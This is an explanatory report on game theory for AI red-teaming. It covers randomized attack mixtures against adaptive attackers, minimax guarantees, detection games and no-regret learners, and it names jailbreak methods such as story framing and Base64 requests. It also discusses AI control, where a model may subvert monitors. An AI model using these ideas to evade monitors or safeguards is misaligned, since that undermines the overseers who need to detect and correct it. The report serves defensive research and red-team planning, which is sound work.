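# Randomized mixtures of simple attacks compared with adaptive attackers

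## Attacks, defenses and the claim about random mixtures

Developers test the safeguards on their AI systems by having people or programs attack them. An attack is any method of getting a system to do something its developer or operator wants to prevent. A defense is anything meant to stop attacks, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Some attackers choose a method in advance and keep to it, while others change their method after studying the defense or seeing how it responds.

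One claim is that an attacker who picks at random among a few simple attacks can sometimes do better against a defense than one who learns from each result. Security researchers usually expect the attacker who learns to do better.

A simple attack here is a method fixed in advance that does not change in response to the defense's answers. It counts as simple even if an expert spent weeks devising it. It might be a prompt that asks for forbidden instructions as part of a short story, or the same request written in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A randomized mixture picks one simple attack for each attempt with set probabilities, such as the story 70% of the time and the Base64 request 30% of the time.

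### Who attacks what

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack on large language models. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. A prompt injection exploits the way applications join untrusted text to instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The injection is indirect when the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, like a web page or an email.

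Jailbreaks and indirect injections call for different defenses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model facing a jailbreak only needs to refuse. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) facing an indirect injection is working for an innocent user, so it has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the page to finish the job. A defense that halts at anything suspicious therefore fails the user even when it stops the attacker.

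A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system to test it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. The team stands in for future attackers, so if its methods are weaker than theirs, the defense will look safer than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as one challenge of red-teaming that teams sometimes fail to find vulnerabilities. Whether a random mixture of attacks can beat an attacker that learns therefore matters to anyone deciding how a red team should use its time.

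It matters especially for AI control. An AI control protocol is a set of safeguards meant to prevent harm even if the AI model works against its operators. For example, a weaker but more trusted model might read everything a stronger model writes and pass suspicious items to a person. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says control needs its own field because developers do not design safeguards against misuse to withstand deliberate subversion by the model itself. In a control test, the red team plays the part of a model that may get very few attempts at an attack and may be exposed by a single failed one.

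### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that in jailbreak research this is normally the share of goals (individual harmful requests) that the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. It also shows that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal.

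The number of attempts can affect an attacker's success rate more than any other factor. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For example, an attacker who succeeds on 1 percent of attempts has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts at the same goal. The same attacker can therefore have a 1 percent success rate per attempt and a 98 percent success rate per target.

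The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can also distort the comparison. Write α for the true success rate, t for the share of real successes the judge recognizes, and f for the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then tα + f(1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a true rate of 50 percent is measured as 60 percent on one system and 46 percent on another, although the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. The same distortion can occur between two attack methods on one system. For example, attacks that append nonsense strings may provoke garbled replies that some judges score as successes. A fair comparison between a mixture and a learner needs the same goals, the same number of tries, and a judge whose error rates are similar for both.

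### Three meanings of "adaptive"

*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defending systems that look up documents before they answer, notes that the literature uses "adaptive attacker" loosely. He et al. attribute part of the problem to a difference between two research communities. Machine learning researchers tend to call attackers adaptive if they know the defense, while security researchers reserve the word for attackers who refine an attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. More recent work on trained attackers has added another usage.

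The machine learning usage comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack is one that the attacker builds after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the defenders then change the defense, the attack has to account for the change. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use the term the same way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and stress that such attacks need not be complicated even when the defense is. How much the attacker knows varies from paper to paper. Tramèr and colleagues assume access to the model's weights, while in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) the adaptive attacker knows a defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules but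 not its weights.

An attacker can know how a defense works and still never adjust the attack in response to results. *RATION* (2026), which describes an access-control system for AI agents, includes such an attack in its tests. The attacker tailors a single prompt to the defense by hand and never revises it. This attack is adaptive in the machine learning sense, but it is also a simple attack, so a randomized mixture could include it unchanged.

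An attack can adjust from query to query without being tailored to a particular defense. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a widely used search program, has one language model rewrite a candidate prompt in light of earlier replies while another scores how close each attempt came, and it drops the unpromising branches. It can do this without any description of the defense. The program is adaptive in the security community's usage, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) does not count it as adaptive when researchers run it off the shelf. The paper defines an adaptive attacker as one who explicitly changes strategy to counter the defense's design and spends considerable resources doing so.

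Researchers also train attackers. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses "adaptive" for a language model whose weights are updated over many iterations, so that the kinds of attack that succeeded become more likely. This training can rely only on whether each attack succeeded, without any information about how the defense works. The trained attacker also doesn't have to adjust between queries. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) covers single-turn and multi-turn attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The single-turn attacker does all its learning during training, since it writes one prompt and has no later turn in which to use the response.

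The claim about random mixtures concerns attackers who adjust between queries and attackers shaped by training. It does not imply that knowing the defense is useless. An attacker who understands a defense perfectly may still conclude that a random mixture is the best plan available, and that knowledge will help them choose the attacks and their probabilities.

### Three meanings of "outperform"

Suppose a filter has two settings and can use only one at a time. One setting catches every forbidden request told as a story, and the other catches every forbidden request in Base64. Any request the filter misses succeeds. One attacker has learned that stories work and now sends only stories. Another tosses a coin before each attempt to choose between a story and a Base64 request.

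If the filter stays on the Base64 setting, an attacker who always uses the story succeeds every time, while one who tosses a coin to choose between the story and Base64 succeeds half the time. Learning which attack works therefore doubles the average success rate per attempt against the current defense.

If the defender chooses the setting after finding out how each attacker operates, the story-teller's success rate drops to zero. The coin-tosser still succeeds half the time, because the defender knows the probabilities but not how the next toss will land. An attacker's guaranteed success is its success rate against the defender's best response, and game theorists call the highest such guarantee the value of the game. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, analyze attack detection in these terms, with an attacker and a defender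 who each choose in anticipation of the other. Their attacker's payoff is the reward from the attack minus a penalty if the defender detects it. They interpret the penalty as the future attacks an exposed attacker can no longer make. This interpretation fits AI control well, and a plain success rate doesn't account for that loss.

Finally, with the filter off, both attackers succeed every time, so they are level on both measures so far. But the coin-tosser will soon have shown the developer two weaknesses and the story-teller only one. For a red team whose purpose is to get things fixed, the number of distinct weaknesses found may matter most. That number can stay low while successes pile up. As He and colleagues describe, an attacking program that discovers one effective trick, such as telling an agent that the user's task is already complete, can keep succeeding by rewording it. Training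 a defense on thousands of those rewordings may repair only one vulnerability. If the goal is to find weaknesses, another alternative to a random mixture, besides the learner, is the union of attacks, which means running every attack in the set and counting a success if any one works.

Comparing the same two attackers therefore gives three different results, depending on the measure. The claim that a random mixture "beats" an adaptive attacker means very little unless it specifies which measure is used.

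### The argument in three premises

The case for the mixture rests on three premises.

1. The defense responds to the attacks it meets, or its developers tuned it to the attacks they expected.
2. The defender can predict the learning attacker's next move, or the attacker's learning is slow or costly.
3. No single repair stops every attack in the mixture.

The first half of the opening premise, that defenses respond to attacks, is false for many published defenses. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) observes that jailbreak defenses typically stay unchanged while the attacker keeps learning about them, and proposes one that learns from the attacks it encounters. A defense that changes because of the attacks it has seen is a responding defense; the usual kind is a fixed defense. Tuning to expected attacks is much more common. Nasr and colleagues note that many developers design defenses around specific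 known attacks, for example by training the model on them. Such defenses may be vulnerable to unexpected attacks, but this gives the mixture an advantage over a learning attacker only if the mixture contains such an attack and the learning attacker takes a long time to find one. This half of the premise therefore depends on the next premise.

A learner who repeats whatever worked and switches after a failure is predictable. A defender who has worked out this rule can set the filter correctly every time, so the learner never succeeds after the first attempt. The coin-tosser still succeeds half the time, because the defender can't predict random choices. A defender can be predictable too. If the defender always sets the filter to catch whichever attack last succeeded, a cleverer learner will notice, alternate between stories and Base64, and succeed every time. The coin-tosser still succeeds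 only half the time, because choosing at random doesn't exploit the defender's pattern.

The number of runs that adaptive attacks need supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues report that search-based attacks can need hundreds of runs of the target agent for each task, and the iterative attackers in *RATION* may use up to 200. This is no obstacle when attackers can easily make many queries and nobody is monitoring them. But an attacker who gets only five attempts, or whom the defender blocks after one detected failure, cannot learn this way. The mixture needs no feedback, though someone has to assemble a decent set of attacks beforehand.

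The remaining premise is that no single defense stops all the attacks. Stories and Base64 look very different, but a filter that checks the model's answers instead of the requests might stop both. The minimum success rate guaranteed by tossing a coin between them would then be zero, even with a fair coin. Different wording is weak evidence that attacks are distinct, because a defender can treat ten prompts that depend on one weakness as a single attack.

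The claim fails when these premises don't hold. Against a fixed defense that an attacker can query with little effort, the learner finds the attack that works best and repeats it, while the mixture still uses worse attacks on some attempts. Against a defense that responds but cannot anticipate the learner, the learner may find new weaknesses faster than the defense repairs them. If one repair blocks every attack in the mixture, randomizing among them doesn't help the attacker.

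## Unpredictability and what a mixed strategy guarantees

The coin-tosser in the filter example succeeds half the time whichever setting the defender picks. The minimax theorem, from von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), generalizes this result to two-player games in which each player has a finite list of options and one player's gain is always the other's loss (a zero-sum game). A player who uses the same option every time plays a pure strategy, while one who picks among the options with set probabilities plays a mixed strategy. A randomized mixture of attacks is therefore a mixed strategy for the attacker.

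### The minimax theorem

Write M(i, j) for the success rate of attack i against defense j. An attacker who uses attack i with probability pᵢ succeeds against defense j at the average rate Σᵢ pᵢM(i, j). The lowest of these averages, over all the defenses, is what the attacker can count on. The defender can mix too, using defense j with probability qⱼ. Attack i then succeeds at the rate Σⱼ qⱼM(i, j), and the highest of these is the most the defender can suffer. According to the theorem, if both sides choose their probabilities as well as possible, the two numbers are equal:

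max over p of min over j of Σᵢ pᵢM(i, j) = min over q of max over i of Σⱼ qⱼM(i, j)

This common number is the value of the game. The left side can't be larger than the right, because the attacker's guarantee and the defender's limit must both hold when the two strategies are played against each other. Equality is much less obvious. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, recounts that the French mathematician Émile Borel was the first to see the importance of mixed strategies, but that he tried and failed to prove the equality and came to doubt it.

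With pure strategies, the result one player can guarantee is often lower than the limit the other can enforce. Forgó illustrates this with a penalty kick, using invented but plausible numbers. A kicker who always shoots to the same side can count on 5 goals in ten against a goalkeeper who knows this. The goalkeeper's best fixed choice, staying in the middle, limits the kicker to 8. When both randomize optimally, the two figures meet at about 7.17. The kicker's best mixture sends about 42 percent of shots to each side and 17 percent down the middle, even though a kicker who always shot down the middle could count on only 3 goals in ten.

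### Two attacks and two settings

Suppose an attacker has two attacks, A and B, and a defender can tune a defense against either one but not both. The attacker's success rates are as follows.

| | Defense tuned to A | Defense tuned to B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 50% |
| Attack B | 70% | 20% |

An attacker who always uses A is guaranteed only a 10 percent success rate, because the defender can tune to A. Always using B guarantees 20 percent. If the attacker chooses between them with a fair coin, the success rate is (10 + 70)/2 = 40 percent when the defender tunes to A and (50 + 20)/2 = 35 percent when the defender tunes to B. Randomizing therefore raises the best guarantee from 20 to 35 percent without a new attack or any information about the defense.

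A slightly biased coin does better still. If the attacker uses A with probability p, the success rates in percent are:

- defense tuned to A: 10p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 60p
- defense tuned to B: 50p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 30p

The first rate falls as p rises and the second grows, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. Setting 70 − 60p = 20 + 30p gives p = 5/9, and both rates are then 36.7 percent.

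The best mixture uses A more often than B, even though B has the better guarantee on its own, because the probabilities have to leave the defender with nothing to gain from changing the setting. Retuning from A to B lowers attack B's success rate by 50 points and raises attack A's by 40. These effects cancel when 40p = 50(1 − p), which again gives p = 5/9. An attacker who instead weighted the attacks by their individual guarantees would use B two thirds of the time and could count on a success rate of only 30 percent, which is lower than the fair coin guarantees.

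The defender can do the same calculation. Tuning to A with probability q holds attack A to 50 − 40q percent and attack B to 20 + 50q percent. Both equal 36.7 percent at q = 1/3. So the attacker can guarantee getting at least 36.7 percent on average, and the defender can guarantee giving up no more than that, which makes 36.7 percent the value of the game.

The guarantee holds even if the defender knows that the attacker uses A five times in nine, but not if the defender learns which attack is coming in time to retune. If the opening message of each attempt revealed the attack, the defender could match it every time, and the mixture would succeed only 14.4 percent of the time. The guarantee also covers only the defenses in the table. If the defender found a third setting that held both attacks to 15 percent, the value of the game would drop to 15 percent.

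### When the defense stays put

Now suppose the attacker knows that the defender has tuned the defense to A and can't change it. The attacker should use B every time, which succeeds 70 percent of the time. If the defense is instead fixed on the other setting, the attacker should always use A, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. The 5/9 mixture succeeds 36.7 percent of the time in both cases.

No mixture can beat the best reply to a frozen defense. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the success rates of the available attacks against it, and let s* be the largest. Then any mixture succeeds at the rate

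p₁s₁ + … + pₙsₙ ≤ (p₁ + … + pₙ)s* = s*,

because an average never exceeds its largest term.

This holds for any number of attacks and any kind of defense, including one that randomizes with fixed probabilities, since each sᵢ can itself be an average. For example, against a defender who tunes to A a third of the time, both attacks and every mixture of them succeed 36.7 percent of the time, so a mixture matches the best single attack but can't beat it.

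The same argument applies when the attacker is unsure which setting the defense is on. If the attacker thinks the two settings are equally likely, attack A has an expected success rate of 30 percent and attack B of 45 percent, so B is the better choice for a single attempt. The reason to randomize is that the defender may predict the attacker's choice, but uncertainty about a frozen defense is not enough by itself.

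Over many attempts, an attacker can learn which attack works. The attacker's regret is how far its results fall short of those of the best single attack, chosen in hindsight. When attempts take little effort, this shortfall is small compared with the gap between 70 and 36.7 percent, which is why experiments on frozen defenses tend to favor attackers who adapt.

### Why the order of moves matters

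A defender can exploit an attacker who always responds to the last defense seen. If the defense was last tuned to A, the attacker will use B next, so the defender tunes to B and the attack succeeds 20 percent of the time. The attacker then switches to A, the defender tunes to A, and the attack succeeds 10 percent of the time. These two rounds alternate, so the attacker averages 15 percent. Although this attacker identifies the last defense correctly every time, it does worse than one who always uses B, which succeeds 20 percent of the time even against a defense tuned to it.

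The trouble arises because the defender anticipates the next attack. If the defender is instead just as naive as the attacker and always tunes to the last attack seen, the two sides cycle through all four cells of the table, and the attacker averages (10 + 70 + 20 + 50)/4 = 37.5 percent. That is slightly more than the value of the game, but it isn't guaranteed, because it lasts only until the defender notices the pattern.

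The outcome depends on which side knows the other's choice before making its own. The next table shows the attacker's success rate when one side commits to its best choice first and the other then makes its best reply.

| Who commits first, and to what | Attacker's average success |
|---|---|
| The attacker, to one attack | 20% |
| The attacker, to a mixture of attacks | 36.7% |
| The defender, to a mixture of settings | 36.7% |
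| The defender, to one setting | 50% |

The attacker gains 30 points by going second when both sides use pure strategies, but gains nothing when both use mixed strategies, because knowing the other side's probabilities doesn't reveal its next move. Another way to state the minimax theorem is that it doesn't matter who announces a strategy first if both sides may randomize.

An attacker who studies a frozen defense and one who responds to the last defense seen are using the same method. The first gets 70 or 50 percent and the second gets 15, because the first attacker's information is still correct when the attack arrives. Someone attacking a downloaded copy of a model is in the first position, since the copy won't change. Someone may be in the second position if a security team reviews their attempts and they have to wait for the team's changes before trying again.

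Randomizing is most useful to an attacker who has to commit first or who can't tell who will move last. It raises that attacker's guarantee from 20 percent to 36.7 percent. An attacker who is sure of moving last loses between 13 and 33 percentage points by using the mixture.

### Attacks that resemble normal behavior

Real defenders also have to consider false alarms, which changes which mixture is best. In the model from Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender watches a user and decides whether to flag them. Ordinary users behave at random, with known frequencies. An attacker chooses one of the same behaviors, weighing a reward against a fixed penalty for detection. False alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker, so the game isn't zero-sum, but each side's best replies are the same as in a related zero-sum game, so much of the same mathematics applies.

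Dritsoula and colleagues work out the equilibria of this game, that is, the pairs of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own. A pair of pure strategies is usually unstable. If the attacker always did one thing the defender would make sure to flag it, and if the defender used one fixed rule the attacker would step around it. In equilibrium the attacker mixes over the behaviors with the highest rewards, in proportion to how often ordinary users show them. For any behavior v that the defender flags sometimes but not always, the attacker's probability of choosing it is

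α(v) = ((1 − a)/a) × (F/D) × N(v),

where a is the chance that a given user is an attacker, F is the cost of a false alarm, D is the penalty for detection, and N(v) is the share of ordinary users who do v.

Like 5/9, the formula comes from making the defender indifferent, here between flagging v and letting it pass. If attackers did v more often than the formula gives, the defender would always flag it despite the false alarms. If they did it less often, the defender would never flag it, and an attacker could switch to v without risk.

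In one of their numerical examples, users access a target up to 100 times, and ordinary users average 20. Each access is worth 1 to the attacker, the detection penalty is 120, a false alarm costs 140, and one user in five is an attacker. The multiplier in the formula is 4 × 140/120, or about 4.67. The attacker uses each high count 4.67 times as often as ordinary users do, working down from 100 until the probabilities add up to one. By the formula, that happens at 23 accesses. The defender's chance of flagging a user rises by 1/120 with each access above 23, which cancels the extra reward. Every count from 23 up therefore gives the attacker an expected payoff of 23.

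An attacker who always made the full 100 accesses would do much worse. Almost no ordinary user makes that many, so the defender would flag it every time, and the attacker's payoff would be 100 − 120 = −20. No other fixed count would do better. With these numbers, flagging a count the attacker always uses is worthwhile unless more than about 21 percent of ordinary users share it, and even the most common count, 20, accounts for only about 10 percent of them.

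To randomize well, the attacker needs to know what ordinary users do and how much false alarms hurt the defender. An attacker who spread attempts evenly over all 101 counts would waste many of them on low rewards and expose others to easy detection.

The model also assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues think this is reasonable for malicious apps, which may earn money before anyone removes them, but not for a spam filter that stops a message before anyone reads it. A safeguard that blocks an AI model's harmful action before it takes effect is more like the spam filter, so the exact proportions wouldn't apply to it.

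### Why deterministic play doesn't settle down

In research on adversarial examples, the attacker can shift each input slightly in any direction, and the defender can draw the boundary between two classes almost anywhere. Both sides have infinitely many options, so von Neumann's original theorem doesn't apply directly.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that this game has no equilibrium when neither side randomizes. The attacker's best reply to a classifier is to move only the inputs that are close enough to the boundary to cross it. On the positive side, for example, this clears the positive examples from a strip along the boundary, so most of what remains there is negative. The defender's best reply is then to relabel the strip, which moves the boundary and gives the attacker a better attack than the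 current one. The proof requires a small penalty for changing inputs. Without it, the attacker could push every input toward the boundary, even when this achieved nothing, and in some cases the defender would have no reason to move the boundary.

So a deterministic attack designed to work against any classifier is always weaker than one tailored to the classifier in use. The 20 and 50 percent in the two-attack example illustrate this. Pinot and colleagues then let the defender randomize and showed that, for any single classifier, some mixture of two classifiers has a better worst case. They left out attackers who randomize because they knew of no efficient randomized attack.

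*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which randomizing helps the defender. Half of the inputs are negative and sit at 0 on a line. The other half are positive and sit at −1 or +1 in equal numbers. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier labels an input positive only if it is far enough to the left, the other only if it is far enough to the right. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every input. If the defender picks one of the two by a coin toss, the error rate drops to 3/4, because only one of them misclassifies a negative input that has been moved to one side.

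If the attacker always moves the negative inputs to the right, the defender can cut the error rate to 1/2 by using the left-hand classifier every time. If the attacker instead picks a side at random for each negative input, the error rate stays at 3/4 whichever classifier the defender uses.

Meunier and colleagues proved that the minimax equality holds in the large game too, under mild conditions. The most damage an attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier equals the least damage a defender can guarantee by randomizing. They also confirmed that against any given classifier, even a randomized one, some deterministic attack is a best reply. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later gave the first efficient method for finding good mixtures when both sides randomize.

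### A payoff table from real attacks

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, took a more practical approach by making the game finite. They ran dozens of attacks against seven defended or unusual image classifiers, recorded how often each attack worked, and computed the best mixtures for both sides. The attacks used full knowledge of the classifiers, including their weights. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories.

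The mixture computed for the defender used five of the seven classifiers. One applies random transformations to each image before classifying it. Two others, a ResNet and a vision transformer, were trained on adversarial examples. The last two are spiking networks, which imitate the on-off signals of nerve cells. The table gives the share of images each classifier got wrong under six of the attacks, along with the probabilities in each side's mixture.

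| Attack aimed at | Attacker's probability | Random transformations | ResNet | Transformer | Spiking 1 | Spiking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations only | 0% | 83% | 15.5% | 6% | 29% | 21.5% |
| ResNet and transformer | 62.4% | 35% | 42% | 53% | 42% | 40% |
| Random transformations and ResNet | 21.2% | 64% | 37% | 11% | 28% | 29% |
| Random transformations and spiking 2 | 10.7% | 71.5% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 37% | 91.5% |
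| Random transformations and spiking 1 | 3.3% | 34% | 10% | 7% | 100% | 17% |
| ResNet and spiking 1 | 2.4% | 9% | 26% | 10% | 100% | 26% |
| *Defender's probability* | | 23.6% | 36.5% | 3.5% | 27.0% | 9.4% |

The attack in the first row beats the random transformations on 83 percent of images but beats the transformer on only 6 percent. The transformer gets about 8 percent of unaltered images wrong, so the attack has essentially no effect on it, and the attacker's mixture leaves this attack out. All five attacks in the mixture target two classifiers at once, and the one with the most weight works about equally well against all the classifiers.

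Some attacks beat the first spiking network every time, so it would be useless as the only defense. The defender still chooses it with 27 percent probability because most attacks aimed at other models do much less damage to it.

By the published figures, the attacker's mixture causes an average error rate of at least about 37 percent on each of the seven classifiers. The best single attack guarantees 33.5 percent. Mixing therefore gained the attacker only about 3 points, compared with almost 17 in the two-attack example, because one broad attack achieved most of that error rate alone. The defender gained more, about 11 points. The best single classifier, the ResNet, misclassifies 55 percent of images under the strongest attack against it, while the defender's mixture limits every attack to an error rate of about 44 percent.

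An attacker who knew which classifier was running would not need the mixture. The best attack against each classifier fools the ResNet on 55 percent of images, the transformer on 71.5 percent, the random transformations on 83 percent, and the two spiking networks on 99 percent or more.

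## Learning attackers and how they can be exploited

As in the filter example, an attacker who repeats whatever worked and switches after a failure is easy to predict. Being predictable hurts the attacker more when there are more attacks to choose from. Suppose an attacker has five attacks and the defender can block only one each round. A defender who can predict the next attack blocks it every time, so the attacker never succeeds, even though any of the other four attacks would have worked.

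An attacker who picks one of the five at random succeeds 80 percent of the time, because the defender has a one in five chance of blocking the right attack. With N attacks, the rate is (N − 1)/N. If the defender guesses the next attack correctly with probability g, the attacker succeeds at the rate 1 − g. Uniform random choice keeps g at 1/N. No strategy does better against a defender who knows its probabilities, because some attack always has a probability of at least 1/N and the defender can block that one.

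### Why deterministic learners fail

A more elaborate learning rule doesn't help if it is deterministic, so that the same history always leads to the same next choice. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result. In every round, an opponent who knows the rule can give the learner's next choice a reward of 0 and every other option a reward of 1.

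*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states that over T rounds with K options, an opponent can make a deterministic algorithm fail in every round, while the best single option fails in at most T/K rounds. The T/K bound holds because the defender makes T blocks in total, so at least one of the K attacks is blocked at most T/K times. With five attacks and 100 rounds, the learner never succeeds, although some single attack would have succeeded at least 80 times against the same blocks.

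Some standard learning methods are predictable. UCB1, for example, keeps an average result for each option, adds a margin that shrinks as it tries the option more often, and picks the option with the highest total. It works well when success rates don't change. But the rule involves no randomness, so a defender who sees the same results can calculate its next choice.

### Regret

Let r(i, t) be 1 if attack i would have succeeded in round t and 0 if not, and let iₜ be the attack actually used. The attacker's regret after T rounds is

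max over i of Σₜ r(i, t) − Σₜ r(iₜ, t).

The deterministic learner above has a regret of at least 80 after 100 rounds. A no-regret algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its expected regret per round shrinks toward zero. No deterministic algorithm achieves this against every opponent, but several randomized ones do.

Regret holds the defender's moves fixed. If the attacker had really used one attack for all 100 rounds, the defender would have blocked it every time, and the 80 successes would never have happened. Low regret therefore means that the attacker did well against the moves the defender made. It doesn't rule out that another approach could have changed those moves.

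### Hedge and EXP3

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is the best-known no-regret algorithm. For an attacker it would work as follows.

1. Give every attack a score of zero.
2. Pick an attack at random, with probability proportional to exp(η × score), where η is a number called the learning rate.
3. Add 1 to the score of every attack that succeeded or would have succeeded in that round.
4. Return to step 2.

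For example, if attack A has a score of 30, attack B has a score of 20 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the attacker picks A about 73 percent of the time. A higher learning rate makes the attacker follow the record more closely, so its next attack is easier to predict.

Step 3 requires the attacker to know how every attack would have done, but attackers usually see only the result of the one they tried. EXP3 ("exponential weights for exploration and exploitation") estimates the missing results.

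1. Start with equal probabilities.
2. Draw an attack.
3. If it fails, add 1/p to its estimated number of failures, where p was the probability of drawing it. Add nothing for a success or for an attack not drawn.
4. Make each attack's new probability proportional to exp(−η × estimated failures), and return to step 2.

Dividing by p corrects for how seldom the attacker tries an attack. If the attacker tries an attack with probability 0.2, each failure counts as five, but the attacker would observe a failure only one time in five, so the estimate is right on average.

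Hedge's regret is at most on the order of √(T ln N). For EXP3, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves that the expected shortfall from the best single attack is at most √(2TN ln N) if the attacker knows the number of attempts in advance and sets η accordingly, and at most 2√(TN ln N) otherwise. EXP3's bounds have an additional factor of √N because the attacker sees only one result per round.

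The next table shows these limits per attempt for an attacker with ten attacks.

| Attempts | Length known in advance | Length unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Regret per attempt can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is almost uninformative after 50 attempts. Even if one of the ten attacks would have worked every time, EXP3 guarantees a success rate of only 4 percent. Lowering the limit on regret per attempt to 0.1 takes about 4,600 attempts.

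These are worst cases, and a learner often does much better. If one attack always works against a fixed defense and the other nine never do, a learner that tries each once will find it within ten attempts. But no algorithm could improve the general guarantee by much. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* includes a proof that every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of √(TN) in some cases, even when success rates never change. In those cases, one attack succeeds slightly more than half the time and the others succeed exactly half the time, so finding the best one takes many attempts.

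### Comparing a randomized learner with a fixed mixture

A no-regret attacker in a zero-sum game eventually does about as well as the best mixture. Whatever settings the defender has used, some single attack would have succeeded at a rate of at least the value of the game. The attacker falls short of that attack's rate by no more than its regret.

The earlier example with two attacks and two settings had a value of 36.7 percent. EXP3's regret limit for that example is 23.5 percentage points per attempt over 50 attempts and 1.7 points over 10,000. The learner is therefore guaranteed about 13 percent over 50 attempts and 35 percent over 10,000, while the mixture that uses attack A five times in nine guarantees 36.7 percent from the start.

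If the defender leaves the defense tuned to A, attack B succeeds 70 percent of the time. EXP3 then guarantees a success rate of at least 46.5 percent over 50 attempts and 68.3 percent over 10,000, while the mixture still succeeds 36.7 percent of the time. EXP3 also doesn't require the success rates in advance, but an attacker needs them to calculate the 5/9 mixture.

The attacker who loses every round does so because it is predictable. An attacker can avoid this by still choosing at random while it learns.

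### How an opponent can steer a learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how much one player, the optimizer, can gain from knowing that the other, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. In this report, the optimizer is a defender who anticipates how the attacker learns.

Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the optimizer would get by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the learner make its best reply. Deng and colleagues proved that the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value per round in the long run if the learner has no redundant options. The optimizer only has to keep using roughly the announced strategy until the learner settles on the best reply.

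Against many common learners, the optimizer can sometimes do better still. A "mean-based" learner, such as the commonly used versions of Hedge and EXP3, almost never picks an option whose total past reward is well below the highest total. The optimizer can usually forecast such a learner's next choice easily from these totals, and it can also influence them.

Deng and colleagues show this with a small game. The optimizer picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first, then the learner's.

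| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the two sides play 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer uses Top for the first 500. The learner settles on Left, the only column with a positive payoff, while Mid's total falls to −500. The optimizer then switches to Bottom for the rest of the game. Left's total soon drops below Right's, which is 0. Mid now gains 1 per round, but its total takes all 500 rounds to return to 0. The learner therefore spends most of the second half on Right, which gives the optimizer 2 per round. Over the whole game the optimizer averages nearly 1 per round, compared with the game's Stackelberg value of 0.

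The learner has almost no regret, since no single column would have earned more than about 0 over the 1,000 rounds, but it could have earned about 500 by switching to Mid halfway through. A defender might do something similar by blocking one attack until the attacker gives up on it, then relaxing the block while the attack's past failures still discourage the attacker from using it.

This trick doesn't work in constant-sum games, where the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number, so whatever one side gains the other loses. A no-regret learner does nearly as well as if it had always played the best single reply to the optimizer's overall mix of moves, so the optimizer can't average more than the value of the game in the long run.

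Exploitation also fails against learners with no swap regret, a stricter standard than no regret. Swap regret is how much a learner would have gained by replacing every use of each option with the best substitute for that option. In the game above, replacing Right with Mid would have gained nearly 500, so that learner has high swap regret despite having almost no ordinary regret. Researchers have known how to convert no-regret algorithms into no-swap-regret ones since 2005. A no-regret learner with only two options is also safe, because with two options no regret implies no swap regret.

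A contest that counts only successful and blocked attacks is constant-sum, which protects a no-regret attacker. The protection can disappear once false alarms matter, as they do in the detection game from Dritsoula and colleagues, or once investigating an attack uses the defender's resources. The protection is also guaranteed only in the long run. Over 50 attempts, the part of the bound that eventually vanishes can be as large as everything at stake. Deterministic learners lack this protection even in constant-sum games, and the blocking game at the start of this section shows how badly they can do.

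### How hard it is to plan the exploitation

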